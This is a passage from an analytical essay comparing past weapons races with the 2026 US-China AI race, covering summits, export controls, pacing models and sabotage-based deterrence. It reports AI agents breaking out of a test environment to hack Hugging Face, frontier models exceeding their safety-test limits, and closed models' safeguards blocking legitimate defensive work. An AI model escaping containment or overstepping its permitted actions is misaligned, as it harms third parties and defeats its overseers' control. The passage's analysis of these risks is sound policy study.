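The Allies' larger mistake was about Germany, though at first they had good reason to fear it. According to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, Germany began a uranium research programme in April 1939, months before President Roosevelt read Albert Einstein's letter warning of nuclear weapons. In 1940, German reactor experiments were comparable to American ones.

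From about 1941 the United States pulled far ahead. A German physicist wrongly ruled out graphite for use in reactors, and his colleagues became pessimistic about building a bomb. The Allies did not know this. Houghton's dissertation on American intelligence describes how they believed Germany was well ahead until they learned otherwise in 1944. In late November of that year, an intelligence team in Strasbourg found strong evidence that the German programme had not gone beyond research and development. The last fears of a German bomb ended only in April 1945.

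The secret memorandum that started the British programme supports the view that fear of Germany was a genuine motive. In it, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued in 1940 that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, and that Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They wrote the memorandum before anyone had to justify having built the bomb, so it is better evidence of motive than scientists' later statements, such as Einstein's remark in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

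A smaller episode shows that a project driven only by mistaken fear of a rival can end when better information arrives. In 1943, as Ord recounts, American scientists worried that Germany might use radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies, and began theoretical work on such weapons themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that a German attack of this kind was unlikely.

The atomic bomb project continued after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Los Alamos physicist who had joined to prevent a Nazi victory, then asked to leave. Many of his colleagues had started with the same motive but stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, he says the reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some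 feared for their careers.

Decades later, Rotblat also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, notes that the story of Rotblat's departure apparently did not become public until 1985 and is more complicated than the usual version. But the remark is plausible, because Groves later said he had seen the Soviet Union as a future enemy almost from the start.

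Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and used two against Japan in August. By then the government knew that it had been wrong about Germany, so it must have had other reasons to continue. It wanted to defeat Japan, and at least some officials were thinking about Soviet power. In terms of the payoff tables, Rotblat had the preferences of a trust dilemma, because he would have held back if he had known that Germany was holding back. The government behaved as if the bomb was worth having even when no rival was close to building one.

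That does not prove that the United States would have started the project without the German threat. It spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years of work, up from $15 million in the three years before. By the end of 1944 it had already paid much of the cost, so finishing the bomb was a better bargain than starting it had been. Most likely, an honest error about Germany did much to start the programme and speed it up, and American interests kept it going once the error was clear.

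### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, according to *Are you really in a race?*

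According to the essay, Soviet officials thought the United States was ahead in fields such as genetics and assumed it would cheat too, and the Soviet Union broke the convention at least partly in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a somewhat different fear, that the United States might catch up, which led Soviet biologists to put performance ahead of safety. Both fears rested on an American weapons programme that no longer existed.

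This error was partly excusable. The convention included no inspections, so the Soviet Union had little way to verify an American promise, and a laboratory that studies dangerous diseases for medical reasons can look much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme until he toured former weapons sites there in December 1991. His account suggests that some officials were sincere and that inspection could change their minds.

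But the belief was also convenient for people whose budgets and careers depended on the programme, so it may have been motivated by those interests. The belief cannot explain why the programme began, because Soviet work on biological weapons started decades before the convention. Alibek's testimony is also weaker evidence because he gave it afterwards, and people who worked on banned weapons have a reason to say that they feared the other side. German physicists similarly claimed after the war that they had secretly not tried very hard to build a bomb, and the Department of Energy says that historians still debate whether this was an excuse.

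An accident in April 1979 provided evidence about the technology when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the death toll at more than 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The Soviet programme continued after the accident at Sverdlovsk, which suggests that leaders found the risk acceptable. If they had built these weapons because they underestimated the danger of an accident, Sverdlovsk should have made them reconsider. But it was a limited test, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. The release was a disaster for one city and posed little threat to the leadership or the rest of the world. Leaders could respond by improving safety or moving production without changing their view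 of the weapons. The escape of a virus that spread easily would have been a much harder test of what they were willing to risk.

The false story about meat shows that officials were hiding what they knew, but a frightened state and an ambitious one would both have hidden a violation of the convention. Soviet resistance to inspections is more revealing. Mutual visits could have shown Moscow that its fears about the Americans were unfounded, which is what a state caught in a trust dilemma should want. But once the secret programme was under way, inspectors would also have exposed it. The refusal is therefore consistent with wanting to keep the weapons, but it is weaker evidence of why Moscow had decided to expand the programme.

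The Soviet Union was clearly wrong about its rival, and error about the technology probably mattered little. Interest best explains why the programme survived Sverdlovsk, but how much of its growth came from fear depends on what Soviet leaders would have done with proof that the Americans had stopped. They would have stopped too in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma American restraint would have made cheating more attractive, because the Soviet Union would have been the only superpower with such weapons. There was never a clean test of this. When Alibek toured the American sites, the Soviet Union was within weeks of dissolving, and Yeltsin's order to end the programme in 1992 came from a new government with less money and different aims.

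## What American and Chinese conduct shows

Researchers studying the AI race have to work mainly from speeches, summit texts and export rules, without the secret memoranda available to historians of the atomic bomb. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on how fast it develops the technology. Researchers can infer a good deal from the two countries' public conduct about what each hopes to gain, but very little about how dangerous each believes AI to be.

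### What the two governments say about the danger

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In its more measured action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House acknowledged that developers poorly understand how their most capable models work. It called for research on controlling these models and for tests of whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. But it treated unpredictable behaviour mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake.

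American officials sent mixed signals about controlling AI in 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting President Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Yet his administration had also arranged to examine frontier models itself, under a voluntary framework that came out of an August White House meeting with leading AI companies, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

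Chinese officials have spoken more openly about loss of control. A national standards committee listed it among AI's risks in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025. Standing beside Trump on 24 September 2026, Xi said AI should stay "always under human control". He repeated the appeal in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

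None of these statements includes a probability of catastrophe. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a government that keeps building frontier AI thinks the risk is low or accepts a high risk.

Xi's words are also weak evidence that China's estimate of the risk is higher than America's. Calling for human control doesn't require China to give anything up, and the country in second place benefits if the leading country slows down. Roytburg points out that Xi's phrase closely matched what speakers had told the United Nations Security Council a day earlier, and that it let China present itself as the responsible power. Trump's confidence is just as hard to interpret. He may think the risk is small, or he may want to avoid helping people who favour regulation.

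### What each side hopes to gain

Both governments have been clearer about their aims. In *Winning the Race*, the White House described a contest for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If he means this, he sees a large difference between winning and coming second, and in most of the models that difference drives states to race.

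China's published aims put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xi has also called for self-reliance in AI chips and software. Abroad, China promotes open models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. Roytburg notes that none of them is a major Western democracy.

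Open models could in principle make a race safer. In Gan's model of a race, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Regardless of its effect on safety, openness suits a country that is slightly behind, because it wins users abroad and makes the leader's closed models less valuable. China's support for open models is therefore weak evidence that it wants a slower race.

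Each side also presents the other's lead as a threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled the talks with China, said in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on another model's output) and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. China called the accusation groundless.

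Chinese complaints are mostly about exclusion. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that China blames a "zero sum" American mindset. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

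Export controls are stronger evidence than speeches because they cost the country that imposes them. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. American companies give up sales, although Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence. China proposed its own controls in October. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies and exempts those already made public in open-source releases or papers.

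The chip controls slow China without slowing the United States. A government that worried only about a shared catastrophe would have reason to restrain its own developers as well, so the controls are good evidence that Washington values its lead. Washington would want a lead whether it hoped to dominate, feared being dominated, or believed that China's systems were less safe than its own, so the controls are not evidence for any one of these motives over the others.

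### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In 2026, both governments received much the same evidence that advanced AI could be dangerous. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) writes that officials in both countries became more worried after April, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists later cases in which Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went beyond the limits of their safety tests. Because models from both countries were involved, neither government could treat the problem as purely foreign.

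The table separates what the two governments put in writing at their three summits that year from what leaders and officials only said.

| Summit | Written down | Only said | Limit on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | No formal AI dialogue | The two sides would hold talks on AI | None reported |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and Xi wanted it under human control | None |
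| Shenzhen, 19 November | Nothing on military AI | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI needs "minimum guardrails" | None reported |

Observers disagreed about the value of the May summit. A Chinese scholar writing from Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising and that the meeting had helped put AI on a more practical footing. The sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

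The talks became more concrete on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI.

After the Washington summit, each government published a list of results. AI is the seventh of eight points in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses nearly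 the same words, as a comparison in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Neither version includes a commitment on the pace of development or a right to inspect the other country's laboratories.

The main difference between the two texts is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, wherever the Chinese ministry wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed human abilities. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt it, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". Although the disagreement is trivial, it is a reason to be cautious when only one government describes an unwritten understanding.

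The incident channel may be modest. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use it. Just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

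Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that such a channel needs no strategic trust, only a recognition by both countries that they share some vulnerabilities. The channel is therefore easier to create, but its existence is little evidence of trust. A government can also value talks without wanting restraint. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat whom Chow quotes, argued that dialogue helps the United States see where China is succeeding and failing in AI, and understand its vulnerabilities.

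In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two governments would use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans included no commitment to slow development.

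In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that he and Xi still agreed that some basic safeguards were needed. The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans to take part in military decisions involving AI.

Bessent first said this understanding meant that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow smaller operations to begin without one. Outsiders can't check the wording because the agreement was missing from the written statements released after the talks, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and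 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even a precise version would restrict only how armed forces use AI, and both countries would remain free to make it as capable as they can.

### An accord among companies

Four days after the Washington summit ended, the White House announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its parties are companies, though its name could suggest a treaty. Gan reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Neither China nor any Chinese company is a party.

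The six companies committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it to reduce risk somewhat if the audits lead companies to work harder on safety, but not to slow the race, since each company would still gain as much as before from getting ahead.

In Gan's illustrative model, if every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. A common limit on the speed of capability research would reduce it far more, by stretching the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. But a limit that applied only to the six signatories would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue at full speed.

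### The American dispute over pacing

Some of the people who build frontier AI have asked for slower development than their government wants. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its work so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify each other's promises. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

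In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example to keep out competitors.

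The charge has some merit. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements that the laboratory heads favour, and that companies that sell closed models have commercial reasons to want limits on open ones. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

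But the laboratory heads would also lose something by slowing down, and they know their own systems better than most officials do, so their warnings deserve more weight than a rival government's would. An administration that wants to win the race has an obvious motive to dismiss those warnings. Each side can accuse the other of believing what suits it, but these accusations don't establish how dangerous the technology is.

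American officials have heard the country's leading developers publicly warn of the danger and have arranged to review those developers' models, so a lack of warning cannot explain American policy. If the administration is making an honest error, it is because it has found the warnings unconvincing.

The laboratory heads who want a slower pace also see danger in China's progress. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Someone with his views might support restraint if it also bound China and oppose it otherwise, which is how a state behaves in a trust dilemma.

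### How the four views account for the record

Much of what the two governments did in 2026 is consistent with every view. The table covers the observations most relevant to the tests drawn from past weapons programmes.

| Observation | Views it fits | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Both states agreed to talks and an incident channel | All four | Very little, since talks are cheap and useful to any rival |
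| Xi called for human control of AI | All four | Very little, since the statement had no cost |
| Neither state accepted a limit on speed after the incidents of 2026 | All four, but good-faith error only if both still consider the risk acceptable | Some |
| The United States tightened chip controls days before a summit | Mainly conflicting interests and distrust | Some, though it does not separate the two |
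| Trump resisted new guardrails in order to preserve American leadership | Mainly conflicting interests | More, if he meant what he said |
| Neither summit text from September provides for inspection of AI development | Conflicting interests better than distrust | Some, since negotiations had only begun |

Good-faith error would be easiest to recognise if a government had changed course once it saw evidence of danger. In 2026, both governments changed how they talk to each other, and the American government began to review models before release, but development continued. This counts against the view that the governments misjudged the risk in good faith, but doesn't rule it out. The summer's incidents were cyberattacks with limited damage, and a government with a break-even risk of 10 percent might reasonably have raised its estimate from 1 to 3 percent and carried on.

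Trump's stated reason for resisting guardrails is more informative. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that after the September summit he said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had earlier claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was. A president caught in a trust dilemma would have regretted China's position, since Chinese restraint would make American restraint safe, but Trump presented it as support for his own. When Xi publicly asked for coordination on safety, Trump did not publicly ask China to prove that it was serious.

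The absence of inspection points the same way, but a rough calculation shows how limited this evidence is. Suppose that conflicting interests and distrust are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that a distrustful state would have a 60 percent chance of seeking mutual inspection in the first months of talks, and an ambitious one a 20 percent chance. If neither inspection nor a request for it appears, the probability of distrust falls from 50 percent to

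0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 33 percent.

The percentages are invented, and governments may have made private offers. If both kinds of state were 90 percent likely to join a dialogue, joining would not change the probability that a state is one kind rather than the other.

Bessent's remarks give some support to distrust as an explanation for American conduct. He described the American lead as a defence, as a frightened government would, but an ambitious government that wanted its policy to sound defensive would do the same.

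His remarks could also reflect a motivated belief, in that he may sincerely consider American systems safer partly because that view suits American policy. He called Chinese models dangerous a few months after American models had carried out the best-known attacks of the year. But he was talking about people misusing Chinese models, which is a different danger from loss of control, and he may simply have been making a case in public. Only internal assessments could show whether officials require less proof when evidence about their own country's systems is reassuring.

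China's conduct is harder to classify, partly because the United States has not tested it. China objects to measures that would stop it catching up. It may do so out of self-interest, because a freeze at present levels would leave it permanently second, or out of fear that the United States would use a freeze against it. Looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. An offer of equal and inspected limits, combined with better access to chips, would force China to choose between restraint and a chance to catch up. As long as Trump rejects global rules, Xi can call for cooperation without facing that choice.

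On this evidence, American policy looks more like an attempt to gain an advantage than a reluctant response to China, while Chinese policy fits ambition and fear about equally well. Both readings depend heavily on what leaders have said in public. Chinese scholars such as Sun also think the two motives coexist. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he distinguishes competition over chips, computing power and models from shared risks such as biological attacks and loss of control over AI agents. The two governments may well have conflicting interests in who leads but both want to avoid certain accidents. That would explain why they could agree on an incident channel in the same autumn that they tightened or proposed export controls.

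### States behind the frontier

The interest-based account of the ozone treaty would predict that countries without frontier developers push for limits on AI. The European Union fits this pattern fairly well. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of those companies are American or Chinese.

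Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, fits it less well. Its foreign minister told the Security Council that keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority. But Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few leading models. Poorer countries share the danger of a catastrophe but also have much to gain from access to AI. They may therefore support limits on the most advanced systems while opposing controls on the models and chips they hope to use.

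## What bargaining and deterrence achieve if the diagnosis is right or wrong

A state that understands the danger of an AI system and still wants to build it will hold back only if other states change what it gains or loses. They can compensate it for refraining, reduce the advantage it would win, or threaten to penalize it for building. If they misread its motives, they may compensate a state that better evidence alone would have persuaded to hold back, or threaten one that was racing only out of fear.

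### The price of restraint

Let T be what a state receives if it refrains, and C the expected cost of any punishment if it builds. It then builds only if

(1 − p)B − pL − C > T,

which lowers its break-even risk from B/(B + L) to (B − T − C)/(B + L).

In the 12 percent example, Arcadia would gain 1 from success and lose 4 in a catastrophe, so its expected gain from building is 0.40. A payment of 0.40 for refraining lowers its break-even risk from 20 to 12 percent, which is the agreed risk, and it refrains if offered any more. Ruritania, which expects to lose 1.08 if Arcadia builds, ends up about 0.68 better off after paying. A threat that reduced Arcadia's expected gain from building by 0.40 would have the same effect on Arcadia, as would a drop in its gain from success from 1 to about 0.55.

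The payment Arcadia would need in return for not building depends on the risk both states agree on. At 16 percent, Arcadia would accept 0.20. At 8 percent it would want 0.60, and Ruritania would still gain by paying, because it expects to lose 0.72 if Arcadia builds. Below about 7 percent no bargain is possible, since Arcadia expects to gain more from building than Ruritania expects to lose. Evidence of danger therefore lowers the payment needed, even when it is too weak to stop Arcadia without one.

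Arcadia could take a single payment and then build anyway, which is the commitment problem again, so Ruritania would do better to pay in instalments. MIT OpenCourseWare's foreign policy course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, warn against conceding resources that a state can use to take more later. Advanced chips would therefore be a poor payment for slowing an AI programme, and medicines or a share of revenue would be safer. Payments might also encourage other states to start dangerous programmes in order to be paid to stop.

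A state that mainly fears coming second may hold back if promised a share of the winner's benefits. Suppose winning is worth 1 to Arcadia and catastrophe −9, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if Arcadia goes first and 5 percent if it waits for a more careful rival. Going first is worth 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. If Arcadia gets nothing for coming second, waiting is worth −0.45. If the rival guarantees it half the benefits, waiting is worth 0.475 − 0.45 = 0.025, slightly more than going first.

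Reaching AGI first may also bring less advantage than leaders think. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, and leaders who accepted this would have less reason to race. But in the same chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he warns that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people, so the technology could be dangerous even if winning the race brought less advantage than leaders expect.

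### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act before a rival's superintelligence is ready, because it would threaten them whether or not the rival controlled it. They also think rivalry could push states to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI.

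The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would attack first, to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. To keep such attacks limited, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an escalation ladder (a known sequence of increasingly severe responses), communication between rivals, inspections, and data centres far from cities.

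Sabotage may stop a project without deterring anyone from starting it. Let s be the chance that sabotage ends Arcadia's project before it can succeed or cause a catastrophe, and K what Arcadia loses when that happens. Building is then worth

(1 − s) × 0.40 − sK.

If K is zero, this is positive unless sabotage is certain to work, so Arcadia has reason to try. If K is 0.40, a 50 percent chance that sabotage works is enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, discuss a version of this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing its programme to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can help even if they do not stop a project, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend money protecting its data centres and may avoid the riskiest methods. On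 the figures above, sabotage that works half the time would also cut the chance of catastrophe from 12 to 6 percent.

Rivals can sabotage a bid for dominance only if they recognise it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. If China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, officials might also mistake this for the start of a final push for dominance.

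Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose one in ten of the projects that Ruritania watches is a real bid for dominance. Its spies recognise 80 percent of real bids, but they also raise the alarm over 20 percent of harmless projects. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 31 percent,

so if Ruritania acted on every alarm, most of its sabotage would hit harmless projects. Spying can also provoke the rival it is meant to monitor, since agents inside a laboratory can steal its methods as well as report on its progress.

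Critics also doubt that states could agree on a red line, meaning an activity that would trigger sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing one at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis has objected that such a process might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the country's power grid. But a blackout is obvious, whereas AI systems can take over research gradually, with no clear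 moment at which a rival should act.

The most serious objection is that threatening to attack AI sites could lead to escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The threat would still make both sides watch each other for signs of a breakthrough and fear that the other was about to strike. Mazarr contrasts this with the Cold War, when each side could retaliate after any attack and so had less reason to strike first.

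Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. Cyber commands already prepare attacks on rivals' technology, so they think the real alternative to MAIM is sabotage without rules. This is a reasonable defence of escalation ladders and communication, but a weaker defence of making the threat. The argument also assumes a sudden breakthrough. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, in which case no single moment would justify a war.

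### Why repetition may not produce restraint

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper published in June, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but if the two countries play only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often helps sustain cooperation, because players can punish cheating later. In the payoff table used earlier, a state gets 10 in each round of mutual restraint, 12 if it cheats alone and 1 if both race. If cheating leads to racing in every later round, restraint is worthwhile for any state that values the next round at more than 18 percent of the current one.

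In Root's model, however, repeated play makes instability worse, as do preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons", the powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring. A simple extension of the payoff table shows how such weapons can undermine the threat of later punishment, since a defeated rival can no longer punish the state that cheated. Suppose each state values the next round at 90 percent of this one, so lasting restraint is worth 100. A state that cheats has some chance of winning permanently, which is worth 30 a round from then on. If it doesn't win, both states race. Cheating is the better choice if the chance of a permanent win is above about 30 percent.

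Root finds that conditions for cooperation could still emerge once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems.

### A pacing rule that enforces itself

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing AI firms would slow down without a treaty or a regulator. Each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research.

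Under the pacing rule, a leader that is level with safety research moves no faster than g while the other firm catches up. After that, both advance at speed g. Each firm can enforce the rule by threatening to race forever if the other ever speeds up.

Whether the rule holds depends on the danger and the profits. In the table, α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the overall hazard of racing. The last column uses one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

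| Hazard of racing (λ) | What can last | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so the threat of a race can't restrain them. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to society.

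In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. With a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down when its rival never will gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately. The firms' problem is much like the trust dilemma between states.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, which previously allowed only racing, would now allow only pacing.

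Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can develop a model privately before deploying it can build up a lead before its rival notices. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formulas imply that pacing can be sustained with a detection delay of up to 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. One unit is the time a racing firm would need to raise its profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can be sustained however long the delay.

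Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But both firms in their model always know how far safety research has progressed, while governments may disagree about that in good faith. If Arcadia believes the research is further along than Ruritania does, it may speed up while sincerely trying to follow the rule. Ruritania would see a breach and carry out its threat, starting the race that the threat was meant to prevent. The firms' profits also grow gradually, whereas a state that expects one decisive victory has less to fear from later punishment.

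### Reassurance from the leading state

A country that leads in AI can also try to convince its rivals that it will not use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might do this, mainly to reduce the risk that a frightened rival starts a war.

They describe two difficulties. First, a government's keeping its promises today is weak evidence of what it would do with far greater power. If an aggressive government expects an enormous gain from domination, it may promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage, then break the promise and accept the damage to its reputation. Second, governments change. A rival that trusts the current president may not trust the next one, or may expect power to change the current one.

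Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival even if it later wanted to. Some such guarantees would need technology that does not yet exist. Reassurance may also have to cover companies, because when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo achieved superhuman play at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

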